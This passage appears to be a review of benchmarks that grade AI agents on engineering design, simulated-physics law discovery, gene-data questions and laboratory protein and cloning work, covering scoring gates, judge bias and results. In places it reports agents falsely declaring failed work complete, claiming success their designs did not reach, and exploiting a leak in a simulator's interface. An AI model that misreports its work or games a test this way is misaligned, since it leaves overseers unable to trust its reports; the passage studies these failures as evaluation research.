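Later tests mostly use the hard constraints as a gate, like the validity gates on the photonic chips. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 optimisation tasks that work this way. In one, the agent has to charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible within limits on voltage, temperature, ageing and lithium plating (metal deposits that damage the cell). A charging profile that overheats the cell gets no credit, however fast it is. The agent starts from a design that already satisfies the limits, makes a fixed number of attempts and keeps the best valid one, so breaking a limit wastes an attempt but doesn't spoil the final result.

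The gate is much harsher when it applies to a single final submission. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models tasks in professional engineering software. Of the 231 runs on design-optimisation tasks, 169 scored zero, 53 got partial credit and nine got full marks. A design that narrowly misses one clearance gets the same zero as an unreadable file, so a gated score gives little information about how close a failed submission came to passing.

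A gate can also deny a good design all credit if one limit is wrong. A gate that is too tight may accept the reference solution and reject every other good answer, so Gao and colleagues tested their graders on alternative valid designs as well as on reference solutions and flawed submissions.

Some requirements should affect the score rather than be pass/fail conditions. One of Chi and colleagues' tasks is to run a data centre while reducing its carbon emissions and water use. The grader deducts 5 points for each computing job that the controller drops and 0.5 for each late one. In a system that monitors patients, a dropped job would presumably fail the task outright.

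### How Google and Mercor made the 85 tasks

Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE), a test Han and colleagues built at Google, combines a gate with partial credit. It has 30 tasks in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. For each task, the agent receives a project folder, averaging 61 files, and must produce the documents a client would pay for. The folders include drawings, spreadsheets, letters and outdated revisions, so the agent must also work out which document applies.

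The tasks were created in two ways. Practising engineers recruited by Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI tests, wrote 44 of them from start to finish. In one, the agent has to check part of a cost estimate against the drainage plans and write a memo with the corrected figures. The rubrics for these tasks have about 21 items each, with a weight of 10 for a crucial number and 1 for presentation. One item requires the memo to give a subtotal of $1,303,717.70, which is a reference answer, so this half of the test is artifact grading.

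Expert authoring is slow and costs an average of $4,663 in engineers' pay per task, so AI agents did much of the work on the other 41. An engineer wrote a brief. Claude Opus 5 then searched for real standards, drawings and vendor data, and used them to build the project folder, the grading program and a reference solution. Another Claude Opus 5 agent attempted the task, usually three times, without access to the grader. If its average score was too high, the first agent read the logs and made the task harder, for instance by adding constraints or changing the objective. The task then went through an independent audit and a review by Mercor's experts, who could make it harder still.

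Most of these co-authored tasks have a list of constraints, about 30 on average, and the grader links each one to its source. Safety and feasibility limits are hard constraints, while rules about documentation and conventions are soft. Breaking a soft constraint lowers the score but doesn't fail the gate. The agent must also list the requirements it applied, with the clause and value for each, and the grader compares this list with the references.

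### The scoring formula

For most of the co-authored tasks, the score of each item in the deliverable is:

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if it meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ measures how good the design is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose design A meets 27 of 30 constraints, and one of the three it breaks is a hard limit. Design B meets all 30 and closes two thirds of the cost gap, as measured by O′.

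| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of constraints met, p | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hard-constraint gate, G | 0 | 1 |
| Objective score, O′ | has no effect | 0.67 |
| Score, s | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Score under a plain rubric | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Under a rubric with equal weights, the two designs' scores differ by 0.10, although one is unsafe or unworkable and the other is compliant and fairly cheap. The rubric would also give 1.0 to a design that met all 30 constraints at a far higher price.

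To calculate O′ for a cost task, the grader needs two reference points: the cost of a naive design, which complies but which nobody has optimised, and a lower bound, which no compliant design can beat. It first divides the bound by the design's cost:

O = c_bound / c

It then rescales the result so that the naive design gets 0 and a design at the bound gets 1:

O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive)

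The grader sets any result below 0 to 0. If the bound is $100,000, the naive design costs $150,000 and design B costs $112,500, then O is 0.89, O_naive is 0.67 and O′ is also 0.67. Design B saves $37,500 of a possible $50,000, or three quarters. O′ always equals the share of the possible saving multiplied by c_bound/c, so it is a little stricter than that share alone.

Both reference points affect the score. With an extravagant naive design at $300,000, design B would score 0.90 instead of 0.80. A bound that is too low lowers the score. If the cheapest compliant design really costs $110,000, a perfect answer gets only 0.84, and the missing 0.16 wrongly suggests that a cheaper compliant design exists.

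The gate in this formula is fairly mild. A naive but compliant design scores 0.40, and a design that breaks one hard limit but meets the other 29 constraints scores 0.39, so you can't tell from a score in that region whether a design is safe. The formula also rewards taking risks that no responsible engineer would accept. An agent that wanted only to maximise its expected score should give up a safe, naive design to attempt design B even if the attempt had only a 4% chance of meeting every hard limit, assuming that a failed attempt would break just one. The agents in this test never see the grader or a score, so they are unlikely to have taken such risks deliberately, but this would be a concern for developers who reused the formula as a training signal.

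Four co-authored tasks use different rules. In the two about routing pipes, power and cables through a building, a plan scores zero if it has a collision or leaves a row of equipment unserved. In the two site-design tasks, an infeasible plan can still earn up to 50%.

| Test | Most that a design can earn after breaking a hard limit |
|---|---|
| EngDesign | rubric points for its other requirements, but no pass |
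| Frontier-Eng | nothing for that attempt, though earlier valid attempts still count |
| EngiWorld, design optimisation | 0 |
| PLE, standard formula | just under 0.4 |
| PLE, building-services routing | 0 |
| PLE, site design | 0.5 |

Average scores from these tests therefore aren't comparable, even when the tasks are similar. A reader who cares about safety would learn more from the share of designs that meet every hard constraint, reported separately.

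### Nearly compliant designs

The best configuration that Han and colleagues report is Claude Opus 5.5 in the agent software Claude Code. On the co-authored tasks, its deliverable items met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. Someone who saw only the 91% would conclude that the agent had almost mastered the work.

The two figures are compatible because small chances of failure add up over many requirements, which is also why so few of the photonic designs passed. An agent that met each of nine independent limits 91% of the time would meet all nine only 43% of the time, so the agent need not be especially bad at meeting safety limits.

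Across all 85 tasks, this configuration had the highest score, 50.6%. GPT-6 Astra followed with 48.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 45.2% and Gemini 4 Argon with 43.2%, each using its best-scoring agent software. Claude Opus 5.5's score varied little with the software, from 47.3% to 50.6% across all seven programs, but its results varied far more by task. In Claude Code, it scored above 90% on seven tasks and below 50% on 48, and it averaged 69.9% in civil engineering but 40.5% in mechanical engineering.

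The scores also give a rough estimate of how well the agent optimised the designs that passed the gate. Its average on the co-authored tasks was 48.0%. Meeting 91% of the constraints accounts for about 36 points, and the other 12 must come from the objective. Only 41.3% of items could earn objective credit, so those 12 points imply an average O′ of a little under a half on those items. The estimate is loose because four tasks have their own scoring rules, but compliant designs were probably still well short of the cost bound, so better compliance alone would not bring the score near 100%.

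The 41.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of the success rate to expect in an engineering office, because the task-building process revised tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved too easily. One way to revise a task was to add constraints, each of which gives a design another way to fail. This selection partly explains the low scores, but they do show that experts and AI agents can still build realistic engineering tasks on which the best models usually break at least one important limit.

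The agents in this test also get no feedback on their compliance, and such feedback seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI's o3 averaged a 34% pass rate without feedback on the full set of tasks. When Guo and colleagues showed it the evaluation results and let it revise, its pass rate approached 60% after ten rounds on a subset of 71 tasks. Without feedback, agents often don't notice that they have failed. Gao and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs, and 74% of Claude Opus 5's, ended with the agent declaring the work complete. In one of these runs, a mounting hole had a role that didn't match the circuit board, but the agent wrote in its final report that the design met every requirement.

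### The parts that a language model judges

Claude Opus 5.5 grades all 44 expert-authored tasks in PLE by reading the deliverable and deciding whether it satisfies each rubric item. It also grades three to six items of written explanation in each of 12 co-authored tasks. Programs check the rest. The written items in those 12 tasks count only as soft constraints, so Claude's grading of them can change p slightly but can't change the result of the hard-constraint gate, and the 41.3% figure doesn't depend on a language model's grading.

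To test the judge, Han and colleagues had three models regrade all 1,159 Claude Opus 5.5 runs that contained judged items. On its second pass, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on 98.7% of items. Claude Opus 5 agreed with that second pass on 95.8% of items and Gemini 4 Argon on 95.5%. Both were slightly more lenient and would raise the overall scores by 2.1 and 0.9 points, respectively. Claude Code remained the best software for Claude Opus 5.5 under every judge.

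They also checked for bias towards a judge's own model. On the expert-authored tasks in Claude Code, replacing the Claude judge with Gemini 4 Argon raised Gemini's score by 3.6 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference combines the biases of both judges, and it shrinks to about 1.2 points when spread over all 85 tasks. That is still half of Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but the bias is too small to change the conclusion that the best agents get about half marks.

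This test shows that the models agree with one another, but all three could miss the same engineering mistake. Peng and colleagues found that the best judges apply rubrics to research reports about as well as human annotators. That is some reassurance, at least for items like the $1,303,717.70 subtotal, where the judge only has to find a number.

### How much room the earlier tests leave

Han and colleagues argue that most earlier engineering benchmarks are saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. It is hard to tell whether this is true of EngDesign. The best pass rate in the original comparison, o3's 34%, is a poor guide to current models, and Guo and colleagues last updated their public leaderboard in June 2025. More recently, in *RRSI* (2026), Xia, Han and colleagues, several of whom also wrote PLE, used an automatic search to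 improve the software around Claude Opus 4.8. This raised its score on 61 of the EngDesign tasks by 4.9 points, so the model can't have been at the ceiling beforehand. The search used those same tasks, though, so some of the gain may not carry over to others.

The evidence that Frontier-Eng is saturated is that the best agent beats the starting design on 46 of the 47 tasks (97.9%). The starting designs set a low bar, since the one for the battery charges at a constant current and the one for the data centre does little except prevent overheating. Chi and colleagues found that even GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, improved on the starting design in all 47 tasks when it had 500 attempts at each. Most of its improvements came in the first 30 or so attempts, and later ones tended to be smaller.

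Chi and colleagues' main measure is a model's average rank among the nine they tested, which can't show saturation because some model always ranks first. It also isn't very stable. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63, but only after the team reran GPT-5.4. Its original average was 5.68, and the other models' results came from their original runs.

The benchmark looks far from saturated on a different measure, which Xia and colleagues call a Medal score. Their improved software raised Claude Opus 4.8's Medal score on Frontier-Eng by 4.3 points, a relative gain of 24.3%, which implies a rise from about 18 to 22. If the scale runs to 100, as their other scores appear to, it is still hard to produce an excellent design, even though beating the starting design has become easy.

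## Grading scientific explanations in simulated worlds

A simulator can also grade a claim about how a world works, such as a law of motion or the cause of a failure. The agent has to state the claim in a form that makes predictions, usually a short program.

In most of these tests, the agent chooses an experiment, the simulator runs it under rules hidden from the agent, and the agent studies the resulting data. The agent repeats this until it is satisfied or its budget runs out, then submits a law. The grader uses that law to predict what will happen in situations the agent hasn't seen, and compares the predictions with the simulator's results. The testers know the true law because they wrote it, but the agent's law can look quite different and still predict correctly.

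### How DiscoverPhysics works

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduces 22 small simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In one, attraction turns into repulsion and back every four units of time. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

In the simplest worlds, one particle stays fixed and another moves. For each experiment, the agent picks the moving particle's starting position and velocity, the times at which to measure it, and two numbers, p₁ and p₂, whose meanings it has to work out. In most of these worlds, p₁ is the strength of the source and p₂ is the moving particle's inertia. The simulator returns positions and velocities, with about 5% random error added to the positions. The agent can also propose a law and use a tool to fit its constants to the data so far. It has up to 16 rounds.

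It then submits a short explanation in words and a Python function with up to five adjustable constants. The evaluator fits those constants to the agent's own data and predicts the paths of new particles. The error is:

normalised error = (mean squared distance between predicted and true positions) / (variance of the true positions)

The agent passes if its normalised error is below 0.1. Wiemann and colleagues describe this as 10% error, but it is a ratio of squared distances, so the typical error in distance can be up to √0.1, or about 32%, of the typical spread in the particles' positions.

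The explanation must also score at least 9 out of 10 on a rubric written by people and applied by Claude Opus 4.6. One world has a screened force, which fades exponentially at long range. To get full marks in that world, the agent must describe the fading, estimate its length scale as between about 1 and 4 (the true value is 2), and identify the roles of p₁ and p₂. An agent that describes an ordinary power law gets 4 to 6. Passing therefore depends on both outcome grading of the program and artifact grading of the explanation.

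### What the models achieved

| Model | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) | Normalised error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

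These are five of the eleven models tested. All eleven predate the current generation, so the pass rates are out of date. The one-attempt column is more realistic, because a scientist with five conflicting laws wouldn't know which to believe.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed more worlds than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 made better predictions. On the eleven public worlds, GPT-5.5 passed the prediction test in 35 of 55 runs and Opus 4.7 in 25, so the explanation requirement probably put Opus 4.7 ahead. The judge was a Claude model and may have favoured Opus 4.7, but it gave GPT-5.5's explanations higher scores when the agents had only two, four or eight rounds.

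The choice of experiments could decide whether a run succeeded. In the world where the force reverses, one Opus 4.7 run saw velocities oscillate, measured for longer and found that the force depended on time. Another Opus 4.7 run settled early on a constant force, then measured over shorter and shorter intervals, which were too short to show the reversal. In the world with invisible particles, neither leading model ever proposed that they existed. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

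The prediction test can also fail an agent that has the right law. In a world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the force correctly but failed on a test particle that passed straight through the source. The force becomes infinite there, so the result depends on how the program handles that point numerically. One submission put the particle at a position of −252.

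### Why the physics is invented

The benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues corrected test known physics, so a high score could come from reasoning, memory or both. In an invented world, an agent may remember an inverse-square law, but that law won't fit the agent's measurements. Wiemann and colleagues also keep half of their worlds private so that models can't learn the answers.

Grading explanations in simulated worlds only partly separates reasoning from recall. Screened forces and extra dimensions are standard topics in physics, so a model trained on physics texts can propose them sooner. It can't recall which law applies in a particular simulated world, however.

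The DiscoverPhysics prompt also warns that the laws may be unfamiliar. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this warning in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* Their agents explore a simulated room of balls and boxes and report what they learn. Fourteen of the 15 scenes have one altered law; in one, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly. A report counts as a discovery only if it states the law correctly and supports all its claims with experiments.

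GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other 11 models made none. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an explicit task and a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Part of the difficulty is therefore noticing that something is odd, but most of it remains after a hint.

A report can also meet one requirement without meeting the other. Claude Opus 5 stated the altered law correctly in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check in 97.6% of runs but stated the complete law in only 19.0%. One unsupported claim fails a report, and Opus 5 explored for about twice as many turns, so its reports may have failed partly because they made more claims. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Yang and colleagues do not report a comparison with human judges.

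The unaltered scene is a useful control because, without it, an agent could do well by always reporting an altered law. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this scene, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary physics without support. In one rejected report, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

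### Ordinary physics with missing numbers

Testers can also limit the value of recall by withholding information. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary mechanics in 105 scenes simulated in MuJoCo, a program for the motion of rigid objects. An agent might have to find a coefficient of friction, or watch several spheres roll and work out which one is hollow. It may remember the right formula, but it still has to obtain the numbers, using 26 tools that let it apply forces, read velocities, add objects and advance time.

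The grader compares the final answer with a stored reference answer, allowing a 5% error plus a small fixed margin for answers near zero, but the agent usually has to experiment to reach that answer. Chan and colleagues found 150 answers that their strict matcher had rejected for reasons such as rounding or describing the right motion in different words.

Accuracy ranged from about 25% to 67% across seven models and four limits on the number of turns. More turns greatly helped some models (Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% with five turns to 66.7% with twenty) but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. One recurring failure was answering too soon. In one scene, the agent should have tilted a ramp until an object slid. Instead, it read the ramp's existing angle and answered after two of its five turns.

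Chan and colleagues attribute low scores to long experimental procedures rather than difficult concepts, because every model scored below 37% on problems with one concept and a long procedure. This explanation doesn't fit well with their results on problems with several concepts, where six of the seven models did better when the procedure was long than when it was short, and the seventh did equally well on both. Each category has only 15 scenes, so the scores may depend more on the particular scenes than on the category.

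Their combined score also rewards haste, since it gives 40 points out of 100 for a correct answer and up to 15 for answering early. With a limit of 20 turns, an agent that answers on turn 12 instead of turn 2 loses 7.5 points. If nothing else changes, ten more turns of checking improve its expected score only if they raise its chance of being right by more than about 19 percentage points. Chan and colleagues recognise this problem and also report efficiency separately.

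### Two laws that fit the same data

Even an agent that experiments carefully can end up with a law that fits everything it measured and is still wrong. Suppose that two agents study the same attraction. One proposes an inverse-square force and the other a screened force:

F_A = 100 / r²

F_B = (100 / r²) × (1 + r/10) × e^(−r/10)

| Distance r | F_A | F_B | Shortfall of F_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.5% |
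| 2 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 80% |

If the grader tests distances from 1 to 3 and allows a 5% error, both laws pass, whichever one is true. At a distance of 30, the force under the first law is five times as strong as under the second. Hidden test cases don't help tell the laws apart if they come from the same range as the agent's experiments.

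More data from that range would help only slowly. If each measurement has a random error of 5%, the agent needs about 17 repeats at r = 3 before the 3.7% gap is three times the uncertainty in the average. At r = 10, the gap is more than five times the uncertainty in a single measurement. Fitting the constants makes the problem worse, because changing the 100 in F_A to 98 brings the two laws within 2% of each other at all three shorter distances.

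In one DiscoverPhysics world, the force falls off more slowly than an inverse-square law, but Qwen3.5-397B submitted an inverse-square law. The submitted law had a mean squared error of only 0.0005 on the hidden paths and passed the prediction test. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the slower decay, the main feature of that world. Without the explanation requirement, this run would have counted as a success.

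In a good experiment, the rival laws predict different results. In one of Yang and colleagues' scenes, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and a second collision changed them back. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would stay red if they swapped colours but turn blue if each flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

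Agents may need prompting to look for such cases. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a DiscoverPhysics agent check after each experiment whether anything new had happened and which conditions it hadn't tried. It found a hidden law that their other agents missed because they stayed in familiar conditions. This is one worked example, so it is only weak evidence of a general benefit.

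*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) generates worlds automatically and tests each submitted program in up to three ways: under conditions outside the ordinary range, under interventions that include some the agent couldn't perform, and over much longer runs. In the 64 worlds without randomness, the program's error on its worst group of tests must stay below a tenth of the system's own variation. *Unsatz* doesn't square the error, so this limit is about three times as strict as the one in DiscoverPhysics.

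GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. The hidden tests revealed that some proposed laws fitted the collected data but failed outside it. In one ecology world, a DeepSeek model revised its program and cut the error on the data it had collected by 76%, but the revised program failed when both populations started at higher levels than the model could set.

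Passing these tests doesn't show that the agent found the true mechanism. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 contained different terms from the true mechanism, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. Some of these may be the same law written differently, while others may be approximations that would fail under other conditions. Ji and colleagues count them all as solved, which is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but a program with the wrong number of hidden variables could mislead someone who wants to know whether a hidden resource exists.

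Ji and colleagues found that agents often failed despite having enough data, whereas Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. Ji and colleagues took the true equations and estimated their constants from the experiments that each unsuccessful agent had run. In 268 of 490 failed investigations, the fitted equations passed the hidden tests, so the agents had enough data but had not thought of the right equations.

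### Success without the right cause

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to give both a design and an explanation. The agent divides protection among seven parts of a drone, tests up to 200 drones in ten batches, and examines the damage on those that return. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so many surviving drones have broken antennas. An agent that sees this damage may strengthen the antenna, which leads to more losses.

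The final design flies in a fleet of 1,000 drones. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Chen and colleagues also tested baselines that use fixed answers or simple rules instead of AI. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%, and protecting every part equally gave 52.7%. A survival rate of 50% might look like partial success, but it is about what the unchanged design achieves.

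In 39 sessions, an agent declared success for a design that fell clearly short of the required survival rate. GLM-4.7 described its mission as complete and predicted that it would exceed the 75% threshold, but only 50.1% of its drones survived, about as many as with no reasoning. It wrote its report before the result arrived, so this was an overconfident forecast rather than a misreport of a known failure. MiniMax-M2 expressed confidence that it had found the best design, but only 31.9% of its drones survived.

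If every model completed every scenario three times in both main test modes, there were 2,520 sessions, and the 39 are about 1.5% of them. Chen and colleagues don't give the total number of success claims, so the share of those claims that were false can't be calculated.

A high survival rate was weak evidence of understanding. AI judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. In the harder group of scenarios, two sessions reached the top range of survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. (Chen and colleagues collected these results after closing a leak that some agents had found by searching the simulator's interface.)

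Understanding the cause still seemed to help. Among sessions with 75% to 85% survival during exploration, those that identified the cause did 3.0 points better in the final trial, while the rest did 4.5 points worse. Designs that look best in a small batch are often partly lucky, and knowing why a design works may help an agent avoid choosing one that was merely lucky. However, few sessions in this comparison had good explanations, and those agents may have been better in other ways.

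### Whether the answer came from the evidence

An agent can also give the right explanation without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by changing the evidence. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about real measurements of gene activity in single cells, such as which gene identifies a certain cell type. An agent could well answer such questions from memory instead of from the data, as can happen whenever a laboratory record serves as the hidden answer.

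For each question, Zhang and Li made three kinds of altered data:

- **Preserved evidence:** they shuffled the cells and renamed the samples, which shouldn't affect the answer.
- **Withdrawn evidence:** they removed what was needed to decide, for instance by deleting the gene in question.
- **Reversed evidence:** they made the data support a different option, for instance by moving a gene's activity to another cell type.

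A statistic chosen in advance showed what the data in every version supported. An answer counts towards evidence-grounded accuracy if it is correct on the original data, the agent changes it or reports insufficient data when the evidence is withdrawn, and the agent switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed.

The Claude agents (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) averaged 95% ordinary accuracy, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. They answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

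The 41% figure leaves out some correct answers that did use the data. About one in five correct runs followed the reversed evidence but kept the original answer when the evidence was withdrawn, often because the agent could still rule out the other options. If these runs count as grounded, the figure rises to about 60%, which is still far below 95%.

Keeping the original answer can also be sensible when a dataset contradicts well-established biology. But most agents that kept it after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often, in 67% of runs compared with 61% overall.

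The best evidence that memory was interfering comes from ten questions in which Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they had already been able to analyse the data. Removing the names makes recall less useful in biology, roughly as invented laws do in physics.

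Ordinary grading would have hidden all this, because when Zhang and Li graded the reversed versions against the original key, a run that followed the new evidence scored lower than one that ignored it nearly nine times in ten. AI judges that read a summary of the analysis did no better, because they were given the same key. Most of the error disappeared when the judges were told to grade whether the answer followed the evidence, but they still gave some credit for answers after the evidence was gone.

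The method works only for questions that a simple statistic can settle. Just 22 of the benchmark's 193 discovery questions qualified, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer.

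## Laboratory measurements as the grader

Zhang and Li used measurements that someone had already made. A laboratory can also grade a proposal by trying it out, but someone has to interpret the reading. If an AI model changes a recipe and 200 bacterial colonies grow in the dish, the number means little until we know how many colonies the old recipe gives on the same day, how much the count varies between dishes, and how many other recipes the laboratory tried first.

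### From a reading to a grade

A protein-design study from Anthropic had most of the safeguards needed to use laboratory measurements as grades. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. The models received a 16,000-word guide to the work and ran open-source design software. They chose where on each target to bind and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and measured the designs.

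A design counted as a success if its binding signal rose with the concentration of the target. To detect this, the laboratories mostly fixed each design to a sensor, washed the target over it and watched for a change in reflected light as target molecules stuck to the design. The same data give the dissociation constant, K_D, the concentration at which the target occupies half of the binding sites. A lower K_D means tighter binding.

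Controls show whether the test is working. All 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP failed, but a known binder on the same plates did stick to it, so the designs were at fault. The signal from one design for a Nipah virus protein passed Twist's quality check, but an unrelated protein produced the same signal, which meant that the sensor was reacting to a change in the liquid rather than to binding. Another target protein clumped together and stuck to the sensors by itself, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded the 120 designs for that target because they could not be judged.

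The laboratories received the sequences in shuffled order, without the model's name or ranking, so nobody could favour a promising design when judging a borderline signal. Neither laboratory saw the other's data. Their results agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured, so the verdict on about one design in nine depended on which laboratory measured it.

Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for settling these disagreements after both laboratories had reported. This is a weakness, because someone who has seen the data can pick a rule that makes the results look better. It made little difference here, since Adaptyv's own verdicts give 336 binders and the final rule gives 354.

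The remaining safeguard is to choose the denominator of the success rate honestly. The 354 binders are 26.8% of 1,320 designs, a total that includes designs the laboratories could not produce. Adding the 120 excluded designs as failures would lower the rate to 24.6%. The choice of denominator matters more in the many competitions where organisers test only some of the entries. Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*, a blog post by one of the winning companies, gives the figures for a contest to bind EGFR, a protein involved in cancer. Entrants submitted 1,131 designs, the laboratory tested 400, and two of those bound more tightly than the drug cetuximab. Those two are 0.5% of the tested designs, but the rate for all the submitted designs is unknown because 731 were not tested.

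### Claude's designs beside competition entries

Adaptyv had already run open competitions or hackathons on six of Claude's targets and measured the entries with the same assay.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
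| Nipah G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude's hit rate was clearly higher on the first four targets, but the differences on the last two could easily be chance. For RBX1, Shanehsazzadeh also had the competition's winning design remade and measured on the same plate as Claude's designs. Its K_D was 45 nanomolar, compared with 26 in the original competition, so measurements of the same design on different days can differ by almost a factor of two. Claude's best design had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar on that plate, a difference that is hard to attribute to measurement error.

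None of this shows how Claude compares with human experts on the same budget. The entrants ranged from experts to beginners and worked under different rules, and Claude's reading list included reports or results from four of the competitions. Adaptyv describes Claude as matching or exceeding human experts on many tasks. Shanehsazzadeh is more careful and says the study cannot show that Claude beats an expert with the same tools, because it had no matched human campaign.

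The TREM2 hackathon comes closer to a fair comparison because AI agents and people entered the same event. According to an unsigned summary on thenote.app, 12 of the agents' 35 designs bound (34%), as did 25 of the humans' 65 (38%). With so few designs, a gap of four percentage points is almost no evidence of which group is better.

The design software may also account for much of the success. Adaptyv separately measured ten TREM2 designs from an automated workflow that used one such program, Proteina-Complexa, and nine of them bound. Claude ran three TREM2 campaigns, and of the ten designs it ranked highest in each, ten, nine and ten bound. Claude had little room to improve on the automated workflow, at least on this easy target.

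The laboratory results were still necessary because the software could not predict which targets would fail. Claude ranked its designs mainly by structure-prediction programs' confidence scores for binding. This ranking helped within a target, and 49% of Claude's top-ranked designs bound. But the median confidence score was nearly as high for the three least successful targets, including MBP (0.68 to 0.70), as for two targets with many binders (0.72).

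Binding a target is also easier than working as a medicine, and Shanehsazzadeh did not test whether any binder changed what its target does. The Bits to Binders competition did test for an effect on living cells. Its organisers built the submitted designs into immune cells and looked for the ones that made the cells multiply in response to a cancer-related protein. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports 707 hits, about 6% of the entries, with team hit rates from 0.6% to 38.4%.

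### Improving a cloning recipe

Claude got one attempt in the binder study, whereas OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, let GPT-5 learn from its experimental results. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how the model tried to improve molecular cloning, a routine way to copy a gene. Scientists join the gene to a ring of DNA, then get bacteria to take up the ring and multiply. The study measured the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA, relative to a standard commercial recipe.

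GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining step in each round. People carried them out, and the best results went into the next round's prompt. After five rounds the laboratory had tested 44 versions. It also tested 13 versions of the uptake step, all from a single round. Standardised prompts prevented the scientists from steering the model towards their own ideas, though they postponed proposals that needed reagents they did not have.

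The laboratory measured each version only once at this stage, which makes the best result look better than it is. If all 44 versions were exactly as good as the standard recipe and single measurements varied by 30%, the highest of the 44 would still appear about two thirds better than the standard on average. OpenAI retested the top eight, and many of their measured improvements shrank. The best improvement confirmed by retesting came from the fifth round.

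The final figures come from three independent repeats. The new joining step gave 2.6 times as many clones as the standard recipe, the new uptake step gave 36 times as many, and the two together gave 79 times as many. The combined effect is close to the product of the two gains, which is 94. OpenAI calls the effect additive, but adding the gains would give less than 40.

Most of the gain therefore came from the uptake step, where GPT-5's simple change was to spin the bacteria down, remove half the liquid and mix them again before adding the DNA. The joining step is more interesting scientifically. GPT-5 added two proteins, one that untangles loose DNA ends and one that helps matching ends pair up. Either protein alone made the recipe worse than the standard, but adding both improved it. This is good evidence that the combination caused the gain, because a change in temperature or timing alone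 would not produce that pattern.

OpenAI does not report how well a biologist, or an ordinary program that varies the recipe systematically, would have done with the same 57 tests, so the study shows that GPT-5 can find a large improvement but not that it does so faster than they would. Scientists had already published a related method that concentrates the bacteria at an earlier stage.

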